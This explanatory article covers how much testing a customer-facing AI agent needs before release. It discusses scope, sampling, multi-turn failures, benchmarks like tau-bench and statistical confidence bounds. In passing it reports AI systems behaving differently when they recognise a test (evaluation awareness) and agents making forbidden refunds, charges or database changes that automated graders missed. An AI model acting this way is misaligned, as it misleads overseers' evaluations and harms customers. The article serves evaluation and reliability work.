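# How much testing a customer-facing AI needs before release: the number, scope, variety, repetition and realism of test conversations

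## What a test before release is meant to prove

Customer-facing AI systems answer a company's customers in text or speech. Many can also look up orders, change bookings or pay refunds. Before release, employees or a second language model play the customers in test conversations with the system, and a grader marks each conversation as a success or a failure. The company uses those marks to draw a conclusion about future conversations. How much testing it needs depends on how strong that conclusion has to be and how closely the test resembles live service.

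*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, documents a chatbot's failure in live use. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt took the flight and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that it "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate"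 and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

One customer's screenshot was enough for Rivers, who did not need to know how many other people had received the same answer. A company deciding whether to release an AI needs to know how many wrong answers to expect, because it cannot rule out all of them.

### Why the same request gets different answers

The chatbot's sentence was false only because it contradicted Air Canada's policy, which was on another page. A test of the chatbot's language alone would have missed the error. Testing therefore has to cover the whole product that customers use: the language model and its instructions, tools, data sources and filters.

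A customer-facing AI does not answer the same request the same way every time. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. At temperature zero the software always takes the likeliest token, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

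A model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which an open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

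The cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch's size, which varies with traffic, changes that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding determines which one the model picks. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic to remove the effect of batch size, all 1,000 answers came out the same, but the fix slows the server down. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, found the same pattern. A machine that served one request at a time repeated its answers exactly at temperature zero. With other traffic on the machine, four of twelve test settings produced more than one answer in 20 tries.

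These differences grow when the system takes a series of actions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of AI agents on programming tasks. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and led to quite different solutions. When an agent attempted the same 500 tasks ten times under identical conditions, its score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Each request therefore has its own failure rate, and the system may handle a question well in testing but fail when a customer asks it.

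### How many failures a company can tolerate

A hypothetical online retailer has a support agent that handles 200,000 conversations a month. That volume is plausible, since Dina (2026) reports in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* that the US insurer Guardian Life is giving AI agents about a million calls a year on dental benefits alone, or about 83,000 a month. The retailer sorts failures into severity classes, each with its own tolerable rate, and counts a conversation against a class if it contains at least one failure in that class.

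| Severity class | Tolerable failure rate | Conversations per month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful answer | 5 percent | 10,000 |
| Wrong statement of policy | 0.5 percent | 1,000 |
| Unauthorised refund or disclosure of customer data | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |

The company has to choose these rates, because no test can supply them. Air Canada's error was a wrong statement of policy. If the retailer's AI made a thousand such errors a month, most of the customers affected would never act on what they read. If one in a hundred errors led to an award the size of Moffatt's, the retailer would pay about 8,000 dollars a month. That might be acceptable to the retailer but not to the ten customers who had to go to a tribunal.

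A single success rate would hide all this. An agent that succeeds in 95 percent of conversations may give an unhelpful answer in the other 5 percent, or it may give an unhelpful answer in 4 percent and refund the wrong person in 1 percent. At 200,000 conversations a month, that 1 percent is 2,000 wrong refunds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. They borrow the practice from older fields such as aviation, where US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. In their tests on simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

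### The inference and its five premises

For each severity class, the retailer wants to be able to say with 95 percent confidence that no more than a tolerable share *p* of live conversations will contain a failure of that severity. The test yields an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with its results, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than *p*. The 95 percent confidence means that if the true rate were above *p*, the system would pass a test of this design at most five times in a hundred.

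That figure accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three requirements for using a safety test to infer how a system will behave in deployment: a large enough sample, representative inputs, and good behaviour that extends beyond the test items. A finer division is useful for a support agent. Besides a large enough sample, the retailer's statement depends on five premises, and each can fail while the others hold.

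1. The test conversations come from the deployment distribution, the mix of users, requests and circumstances that the system will meet in live use. If one live customer in fifty writes about a parcel that a neighbour accepted, so does about one test customer in fifty. Many test suites break this rule on purpose. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describe the industry's usual material as prompts that testers select for being difficult, severe or adversarial.

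2. The test conversations are independent of one another. Suppose the retailer produces 1,000 conversations from ten scenarios, a hundred from each. If the agent misreads the returns policy in one scenario, a hundred conversations may fail together, and if it happens to read all ten correctly, the 1,000 successes may amount to little more than ten pieces of evidence.

3. The grader is right. Kaur points out that the scoring rule defines the event that testers count, so the same system has a different failure rate under a stricter rule. A grader that sees only the transcript will read "I have refunded your order" and cannot tell whose card received the money.

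4. The system behaves in the test as it does live. It may not, because the test environment is too tidy, with tools that never time out and customer records that contain no mistakes. It may also behave differently because the model recognises that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of conventional evaluations.

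5. Neither the system nor its customers change afterwards. In the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues studied, rates of misbehaviour often moved more during one model's time in service than they did when a new model replaced it. OpenAI was also updating the model's instructions in those months, so the cause of the movement is unclear, but updates of that sort are themselves a breach of the premise.

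Extra test conversations shrink the error that comes from chance and do nothing for a false premise. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) expresses this as a sum. Write $R_D$ for a model's performance in deployment, $R_B$ for its performance on the benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), and $\Gamma_a$ for the part of the gap that comes from assumption $a$:

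$$R_D - R_B \approx \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Suppose the retailer's test gives an upper bound of 3 percent for unhelpful answers, below the limit of 5 percent. If live requests are harder than the test requests, that might add 1.5 points, and failures that the grader missed might add another point. The live rate could then reach 5.5 percent, and the retailer would have released a system that it meant to hold back. This sum is only approximate, because harder requests may also be harder to grade, so the size of each part depends on which assumption is corrected first. The paper therefore uses the sum to rank the assumptions by how badly they need checking, not to calculate the gap precisely.

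### Hunting for failures and ranking models

Companies also test to find failures, however rare or common. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system misbehave in any way they can. If a tester at the retailer obtains a refund on a stranger's order at the fortieth attempt, the company learns that its refund tool allows this and can fix it. This doesn't mean that one live conversation in forty will end that way, since hardly any customers will try what the tester tried. Williams and colleagues checked how well prompts that had provoked misbehaviour in the past could predict its frequency in live service. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, results on those prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54 percent of the time, hardly better than chance.

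A failed attack is evidence too, and its weight depends on the attacker. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates for a red team that breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If that team fails to break a given system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the team fails against 10 percent of unsafe systems and 90 percent of safe ones. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as far between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. But if a red team also breaks 90 percent of safe systems, its failure is no evidence either way. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show how much a red-team exercise can prove, and neither team's result can be converted into a failure rate among the retailer's own customers.

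When a benchmark ranks models, they all get the same tasks, so a fault in the tasks does limited damage as long as it hurts all models about equally. The retailer is more exposed to such faults because it needs the failure rate itself, not a ranking. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent on the same retail tasks, changing only the language model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. Even a ranking is less reliable than it looks, since the differences that Bjarnason and colleagues measured between identical runs are large enough that two neighbouring models can change places.

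### τ-bench, the standard simulated help desk

Much of the experimental evidence on testing support agents comes from one benchmark, τ-bench ("tau-bench", for tool, agent and user), which the customer-service AI company Sierra launched in June 2024. It has 115 retail tasks, such as changing a pending order or returning a delivered one, and 50 airline tasks, such as booking or cancelling a flight. In each task, the agent talks with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a customer with a goal. The agent must follow a written policy and has tools for reading and changing a database. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders.

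When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the final state of the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent's replies include any information the task required. An agent that returns the wrong order gets no credit, even if its replies are charming.

Live services have no such answer key, so companies often ask a language model to read the transcript and judge it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) applied both methods to 2,160 conversations from a later version of the benchmark. The judging model gave the same verdict again 98.2 percent of the time, but its verdict matched the database check only 56.2 percent of the time. In 11 conversations the agent changed the database in a way the rules forbade, the retailer's most serious kind of failure, and the judging model passed at least 10 of them.

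The database check can miss a false statement that changes no record, which is the kind of error Air Canada's chatbot made. The answer keys have also contained mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. According to the benchmark page *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some of the faulty keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbade it to cancel. Older airline scores may therefore be unreliable.

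Sierra has extended the benchmark several times. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, and the agent must talk them through steps such as switching off airplane mode. Sierra released the current version, τ³-bench, in March 2026 with corrections to the older tasks. It has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026). Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) created the new banking domain, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the best model at launch completed about 25 percent of the banking tasks, and about 40 percent when given the right documents in advance.

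The same release added spoken conversations. Voice agents from three providers completed 31 to 51 percent of tasks in clean audio, and 26 to 38 percent when the simulated callers had accents and background noise and often interrupted. Sierra now calls acting as a customer-service agent "table stakes", and its newer offshoot of the benchmark, *Hyper-𝜏-bench*, tests whether a model can build such an agent from a company's records.

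## Scope: which situations the test must cover

A measured failure rate holds only for the situations that the test covered. The test's scope is the range of situations about which the company makes its claim, including the tasks, users, languages, channels (chat, email or telephone), conversation lengths and system states. A system state might be a half-shipped order or a payment service that is down. If the retailer tests only English chats about delivered orders, even 10,000 successes are no evidence of how the AI would handle a caller whose parcel is lost. Whether to include damaged goods is also a matter of scope. Variety is how much conversations about the same situation differ, for example in how customers describe a cracked vase.

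An AI's overall failure rate also depends on how often each situation occurs. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o answered 90.9 percent of yes-or-no questions about short passages correctly, but only 55.2 percent of multiple-choice questions from a high-school reading test. It would fail 13 percent of the time if nine in ten users asked the first kind of question and the rest asked the second, but 41 percent of the time if those proportions were reversed.

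### The operational profile

Software testers can decide which situations to cover by using an operational profile, a method John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described in 1993. The profile lists everything users do with a product and the estimated probability of each use, and testers divide their test cases in proportion to those probabilities. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article on StickyMinds, gives Musa's example of a call-forwarding service, adapted from an AT&T project. Fax calls made up 17 percent of the service's use, so they received 85 of its 500 test cases.

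*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) uses a simple example to show the benefit of dividing effort in proportion to use. A product has two functions, one with 90 percent of the use and one with 10 percent. Each contains ten faults, and the team has ten hours, enough to fix ten faults. If the team spends five hours on each function, five faults remain in each, and weighting them by use gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5. If it spends nine hours on the busy function and one on the other, one fault remains in the first and nine in the second, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so the same effort leaves customers much less exposed to the remaining faults.

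Real faults can vary far more than that in how often they cause failures. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

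For the retailer, the main benefit of a proportional test is that its failure rate directly estimates the live one. Suppose the support agent gets five types of request, and the retailer can afford 1,000 test conversations:

| Request type | Share of traffic | Tests in proportion | Tests with disputes oversampled | Unhelpful answers in the oversampled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | 45 percent | 450 | 300 | 6 (2 percent) |
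| Returns and exchanges | 25 percent | 250 | 200 | 8 (4 percent) |
| Product questions | 18 percent | 180 | 150 | 9 (6 percent) |
| Changing or cancelling an order | 10 percent | 100 | 100 | 5 (5 percent) |
| Payment disputes | 2 percent | 20 | 250 | 50 (20 percent) |

### Testing a rare but costly request more often

Payment disputes are only 2 percent of traffic, but they are where the agent can send money to the wrong person. Twenty test conversations are too few to learn much about how the agent handles them. If it gives an unhelpful answer in 20 percent of disputes, a sample of 20 will usually contain one to seven failures, so the measured failure rate will usually fall between 5 and 35 percent.

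Stratified sampling solves this. The tester divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and decides separately how many conversations to draw from each. In the table's oversampled test, disputes get 250 conversations instead of 20. The retailer then can't simply count failures, because the test contains far more disputes than live service does. It has to weight each stratum's failure rate by its share of real traffic:

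$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h \frac{f_h}{n_h}$$

Here $W_h$ is the share of live traffic in stratum $h$, $n_h$ the number of test conversations drawn from it and $f_h$ the number that failed. With the figures in the table:

$$0.45(0.02) + 0.25(0.04) + 0.18(0.06) + 0.10(0.05) + 0.02(0.20) = 0.0388$$

The unweighted count is 78 failures in 1,000, or 7.8 percent, well above the retailer's limit of 5 percent. The correct estimate is 3.9 percent, which is below the limit but doesn't yet account for chance variation.

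Oversampling costs some precision in the overall figure, because the common requests get fewer tests. The standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from chance, is

$$\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}$$

where $p_h$ is the stratum's failure rate. It rises from 0.60 to 0.65 percentage points for the whole service and falls from 8.9 to 2.5 points for disputes. That is a good trade for the retailer.

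Musa also gave extra tests to rare critical functions. In the call-forwarding service, recovery from a hardware failure was one operation in a million, so its proportional share of 500 test cases rounded to zero. Its tolerable failure rate was 4,000 times lower than the whole system's, so Musa multiplied its share by 4,000, which gave it two tests. Two tests can expose a function that doesn't work at all, but they are far too few to verify such a low failure rate.

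Zhao notes that reweighting lets testers use one set of tests both to look for faults and to estimate reliability, provided they know how the test frequencies differ from those in live use. Most red-team prompts don't meet that condition, because nobody knows what share of customers would send them.

### Where the shares come from when the product is new

A company with an existing product can count requests in its logs. For a new product, Musa advised testers to ask the business side, because a company rarely approves a product without estimating how much people will use each function. Musa and Williams estimated that the work takes about half an hour of staff time per operation, for a list that typically has 20 to several hundred operations.

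The retailer has better sources than a business plan, though each has its own bias. Transcripts from its human agents contain real requests in customers' own words, but only from people who thought their question was worth waiting in a queue, so quick questions will be underrepresented. The website's search logs include quick questions, but only as two or three words with no follow-up. A search for "refund" might come from someone who wants to know the policy or someone whose money is missing.

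A pilot with a few real customers is the only source that records how people talk to the AI itself. But its participants may be unusually patient, and a pilot in May will miss the Christmas rush. A pilot is also small, so it can miss rare requests. A request that makes up one conversation in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in a pilot of 1,000 conversations, but would come up about 200 times a month in a live service that handles 200,000.

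Instead of settling on one figure for each share, the retailer can work with a range. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, estimate a share from a log of $M$ conversations, of which $m$ are of the type in question, as lying between

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

where $s$ is the weight they give to whatever they might have believed before seeing the log. With $s = 2$, one dispute in 50 conversations gives a range of 1.9 to 5.8 percent, and 100 disputes in 5,000 give 2.00 to 2.04 percent. The formula leaves out the luck of which conversations happened to be in the log, so the real uncertainty is wider.

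An obvious objection is that nobody can foresee how customers will use something they have never had. Musa replied that even a profile with errors is far better than none, but gave no evidence for the profile on its own. The article says customer-reported problems fell tenfold on an AT&T switchboard, but AT&T had adopted Musa's whole method there, including reliability targets and tracking.

A better reply is to calculate how wrong the profile would have to be to change the decision. If disputes turn out to be more common than 2 percent and the other types shrink in proportion, the failure rates in the table keep the retailer's overall rate below 5 percent until disputes reach about 9 percent of traffic. The retailer therefore only needs to know that the share is well below 9 percent, which a pilot of a few hundred conversations can show. Errors in the shares matter most when failure rates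 differ greatly between types, as GPT-4o's did. They mattered less for a system that Tunctürk and colleagues tested, which extracts hazard warnings from chemical records. When they replaced a fixed 20 percent share of simple substances with a range of 5 to 35 percent, the uncertainty in the failure rate grew from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so most of it still came from having too few tests.

### Requests that are not on the list

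The objection is stronger against the list itself, because reweighting can do nothing for a type of request that nobody thought of. The retailer can still put a ceiling on the damage. If a share $u$ of live conversations fits none of the five types, and the agent fails in every one of them, the overall failure rate is

$$(1-u)(0.0388) + u$$

The ceiling stays within the 5 percent limit as long as $u$, the share of conversations that fit no type, is below about 1.2 percent. If one in fifty pilot conversations fits no type, the ceiling is 5.8 percent, and the retailer has to find out what those customers want and test how the AI handles it.

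Some customers will want things the agent was never meant to do. A customer may ask whether a vitamin is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, or write in Portuguese to an agent built for English. A company can exclude such requests from its reliability claim. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that institutions claim reliability only within a stated "operational design domain", and that they also state what would void the claim. Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) define this term in *AutoODD* as the conditions under which a system can be expected to perform reliably.

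Customers will send these requests anyway, so they belong in the test as a sixth type, in which the agent succeeds by declining or passing the customer to a person. Zhao's example of a support system for billing disputes shows that the company must decide such things beforehand as whether a handover counts as a success and how to class a conversation that the customer abandons. The agent may well fail often on this sixth type. Zhao cites a comparison of older GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models in which the versions adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers.

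The retailer can leave Portuguese out of the test only if the product prevents the AI from answering messages in Portuguese, for example with a filter that sends them to human staff. The test then has to cover the filter.

### Long conversations

Customers often explain themselves in stages. A customer might write that she wants to return a jacket, then that it was a gift, then that it came from a clearance sale. Each detail can change which rule applies. A test that puts all the details in the first message is easier for the agent, and several experiments have measured the difference.

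For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The instructions covered tasks such as writing code or calling software tools. The first piece gave the general aim, and each later piece added a detail. In one condition, the model under test received the complete instruction at once. In another, a second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. A control condition listed all the pieces in a single message, to check that splitting the instruction had lost no information. The researchers ran each instruction ten times in each condition on each of 15 models, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

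The models kept 95 percent of their original performance when they received the pieces of the instruction together in a list, but performance fell by 39 percent on average when the pieces came over several turns. On the tool-calling task, which is the closest to a support agent's work, GPT-4.1 fell from 94.7 to 62.9 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 97.8 to 36.3 percent. Most of the loss was in consistency. The models' best runs were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to guess the missing details, offer a complete answer too early and then keep to it.

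In a smaller experiment with two models and 31 instructions, the loss appeared as soon as the user spread the information over two turns. Repeating all the earlier details at every turn raised GPT-4o's score only from 59.1 to 65.3 percent, compared with 93.0 percent when it received the complete instruction in one turn.

The experiment may exaggerate the loss, because real customers rarely give one fact per message and support agents, unlike the models tested, are usually told to ask questions first. Laban and colleagues nevertheless believe the experiment underestimates the loss, because their simulated user always supplied every detail eventually and rarely went off topic.

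Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison on five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In 977 of 2,989 comparisons, the model did clearly worse when the instruction arrived in pieces, and the size of the loss depended on the model and the task. A model's score on complete instructions did not predict how well it performed when instructions arrived in pieces. They also traced part of the problem to the models' own earlier replies, using 237 conversations chosen because the model had done worse over several turns. In 64 percent of these, replacing one earlier reply with "Acknowledged" could improve the final answer, although simply generating the answer again accounts for some of these gains.

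*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this figure is weaker evidence than the experiments that held the task fixed. *MIRAGE* (2026), however, tested how personal assistants use earlier evidence as the state of the conversation changes, and found that GPT-5 was almost completely stable while smaller open models got much worse. The retailer therefore has to measure the size of the loss on its own agent rather than rely on published figures.

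The test can treat conversation length as part of the profile. For example, the 4 percent failure rate for returns might be the average of a 2 percent rate among the three quarters of customers who explain everything at once and a 10 percent rate among the rest. A test made up only of complete first messages would measure a failure rate of 2 percent.

### Testing the model without the rest of the product

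Many support agents search a company's help pages before they answer, and the search can fail even when the model works correctly. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared several search methods and found that all of them led to worse answers on average when a question arrived in pieces, partly because splitting the question changed what the search found. A method's performance on complete questions did not predict how much worse its answers would get. A test that gives the model the right page would miss these search failures.

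*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the parts around a model matter. The agents had to find and operate specialist scientific software, for example to estimate from images how far away galaxies are. The researchers varied five things: the information the agent received about the task, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly it was told to check its work, its time limit and the size of its language model. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks.

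Of the five parts, information had the largest effect on all three tasks where they could be compared. The gap between the best and worst levels of information was 1.5 to 1.9 times the usual spread between repeated runs, compared with 0.2 to 1.3 times for model size. Telling the agent to check its work raised the share of runs in which it compared its answer with reference data only from 19 to 22 percent, while a tool that scored the answer on request roughly tripled that share. The parts also affected one another. More time improved the largest model's scores but lowered those of the two smaller ones, so a company can't test each part separately and add up the results.

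These were coding agents, and the ranking did not hold for every model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most and information came second. The main finding still fits results from Sierra's simulated bank, where the best model did much better once it had the right documents.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily fix a fault elsewhere in the product. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that if an early step passes on a wrong but well-formed result, every copy of the final agent receives the same error, and a vote among the copies can't remove it. At the retailer, three models that read last year's returns policy would all give the same wrong answer.

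Because customers don't care which part of a service failed, Musa and Williams start from the failure rate that customers will tolerate for the whole service and subtract the failures caused by its other parts. The call-forwarding service was allowed 200 failures per million calls. The telephone network accounted for 95, the operating system for 4 and the hardware for 1, which left 100 for the new software. If the retailer's agent gives an unhelpful answer in 3 percent of conversations because the search brought up the wrong policy, its 5 percent limit leaves 2 percent for all other failures.

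Before testing starts, the retailer should record the version of every part, including the model's text-generation settings and the rules that route requests, which Zhao also counts as part of the system. A test that uses last month's returns policy and search index covers a different product from the one customers will use.

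## How many conversations are enough

The number of test conversations a company needs depends on the failure rate it will tolerate and how many of the conversations fail. The calculation is simplest for a clean test, in which every conversation succeeds.

### Tests without a failure

If the retailer's agent fails in a share $p$ of conversations, one conversation succeeds with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent conversations all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The retailer wants an agent at its limit to have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $n$ gives

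$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If the limit for unhelpful answers is 5 percent, $n$ comes to 58.4, so the retailer needs 59 conversations with no unhelpful answers. It needs 598 with no wrong statements of policy (limit 0.5 percent) and about 300,000 with no unauthorised refunds or disclosures (limit 1 in 100,000). Its customers have that many conversations in a month and a half.

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$ and $\ln 0.05$ is approximately $-3$, so $n$ is about $3/p$. After $n$ clean conversations, the upper bound on $p$ is therefore about $3/n$, or 0.3 percent when $n$ is 1,000. This shortcut is called the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

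The same conversations can serve all three severity classes if the grader checks each conversation for every kind of failure. Running three tests at once doesn't require the retailer to tighten the 5 percent, because it releases the agent only if all three succeed, and an agent over the limit in any class has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that class's test. However, the counts assume independent conversations. Several conversations from one scenario provide less information than the same number of independent ones, by a factor called the design effect.

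### Tests with a few failures

One failure doesn't have to end the test. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, extends the same reasoning to a test in which $k$ of $n$ conversations fail. The upper bound is the rate $p$ at which a test would produce $k$ failures or fewer only 5 percent of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

With no failures the sum has a single term, $(1-p)^n$, and the result is the one above. For small rates the bound is roughly $4.74/n$ after one failure and $6.30/n$ after two. The retailer therefore needs these numbers of conversations:

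| Severity class | Limit | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful answer | 5 percent | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Wrong statement of policy | 0.5 percent | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |
| Unauthorised refund or disclosure | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |

Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval instead, which allows a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* to bound the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The retailer would need 72 clean conversations with a two-sided interval, instead of 59. It can use the one-sided bound because it only needs to show that the agent's failure rate is not too high.

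A quicker method, common in published evaluations, assumes that the measured failure rate $\hat p$ varies from test to test along a bell curve. Its upper bound is

$$\hat p + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If a test finds no failures, the term under the square root is zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero, even if the test had only three conversations. With one failure in 59 conversations, the formula gives an upper bound of 4.5 percent, while the Clopper-Pearson bound is 7.8 percent. The retailer would release the agent if it relied on the formula, but not if it used Clopper-Pearson.

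*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how often such intervals miss the true success rate by simulating tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with known rates. With 100 questions, the bell curve's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The error shrinks with more data but can still change a decision. If the retailer finds 39 failures in 1,000 conversations, the upper bound is 4.9 percent using the bell curve and 5.1 percent using Clopper-Pearson, so the choice of method would determine whether the AI meets a 5 percent limit.

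Bowyer and colleagues prefer two other methods, the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one, because Clopper-Pearson intervals are usually wider than they need to be. That is good advice for reporting a score, but a release test must keep its chance of error below a set maximum. The one-sided Wilson bound would let the retailer stop after 52 clean conversations, but an agent that fails in 5 percent of conversations has a 6.9 percent chance of getting through 52 without a failure.

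### Giving a good agent a fair chance

The smallest test that keeps bad agents out also keeps out many good ones. In the oversampled test of 1,000 conversations, the retailer estimated that its agent gives an unhelpful answer 3.9 percent of the time, which is within the limit. An agent with that failure rate has only a 10 percent chance of getting through 59 conversations without a failure. A longer test that tolerates some failures does better:

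| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 59 | Chance of at most 10 failures in 336 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 55 percent | over 99 percent |
| 2 percent | 30 percent | 92 percent |
| 4 percent | 9 percent | 21 percent |
| 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |

An agent at the 5 percent limit is equally unlikely to pass either test. The retailer would need about 2,200 conversations to give an agent with a true rate of 3.9 percent an 80 percent chance of passing. The test with 59 conversations is a good choice only for a company whose agent is far better than the limit requires.

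Measuring an improvement takes even more conversations. Kaur calculates that if one model fails 1 percent of the time and another fails 0.5 percent of the time, a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### What a clean result is worth

Kaur uses the term "false certification" for a clean result from a system that has a real problem, and calculates its probability for eight public test suites. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1 percent chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and a 59.4 percent chance on AdvBench, which has 520. Even on the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, the chance is 12 percent. For a model that fails once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts keep the risk below 5 percent, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

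*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) demonstrates false certification in two small open models. It tested each model on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, running every prompt five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times. For one model, 790 of the 4,923 prompts that had produced no failure in five tries produced at least one in the longer run. For the other, 214 of 5,610 did. Such results are expected because five tries without a failure only indicate that a prompt's failure rate is below about 45 percent.

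A clean result can also be weighed as evidence between two possible failure rates. Kaur compares a rate $p$ with one half as high. Each clean conversation is slightly likelier at the lower rate, so $n$ of them reduce the odds in favour of $p$ by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^n$$

With 520 prompts and no failures, that factor is about 14 when the rates are 1 and 0.5 percent, but only 1.3 when they are 0.1 and 0.05 percent. At the higher pair of rates, one failure in 520 would still be reassuring, because a model that failed 1 percent of the time would usually have produced about five.

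The right factor depends on the cost of being wrong. If releasing a bad agent costs a hundred times as much as delaying a good one, and the company starts from even odds, Kaur's rule requires a factor of 100. For the retailer's limit of 0.5 percent on wrong statements of policy, that means 1,836 clean conversations instead of 598. The usual 95 percent is a convention, and a company that knows what its mistakes cost has a reason to choose a different level.

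### Testing again after a fix

Suppose the retailer wants to show that some failure rate is below 1 percent, which takes 299 clean conversations. Whenever a conversation fails, the engineers adjust the agent's instructions and run a fresh batch, until a batch is clean. If the agent fails 1 percent of the time and the adjustments make no difference, each batch has a 5 percent chance of being clean. The chance that at least one of ten batches is clean is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40 percent. Anyone who sees only the last batch will take it for proof. Reusing the same 299 conversations would be worse, because the engineers could fix the failures in those conversations without improving the agent on any others.

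Extending a test instead of restarting it causes the same problem on a smaller scale. A retailer might use the table of required conversations to plan for 59, then extend the test to 93 if one fails and to 124 if two do. An agent that fails 5 percent of the time would have a 9.3 percent chance of passing at one of those three points. The upper bound falls slightly after every success and jumps after every failure, so a tester who watches it can stop when it happens to be low.

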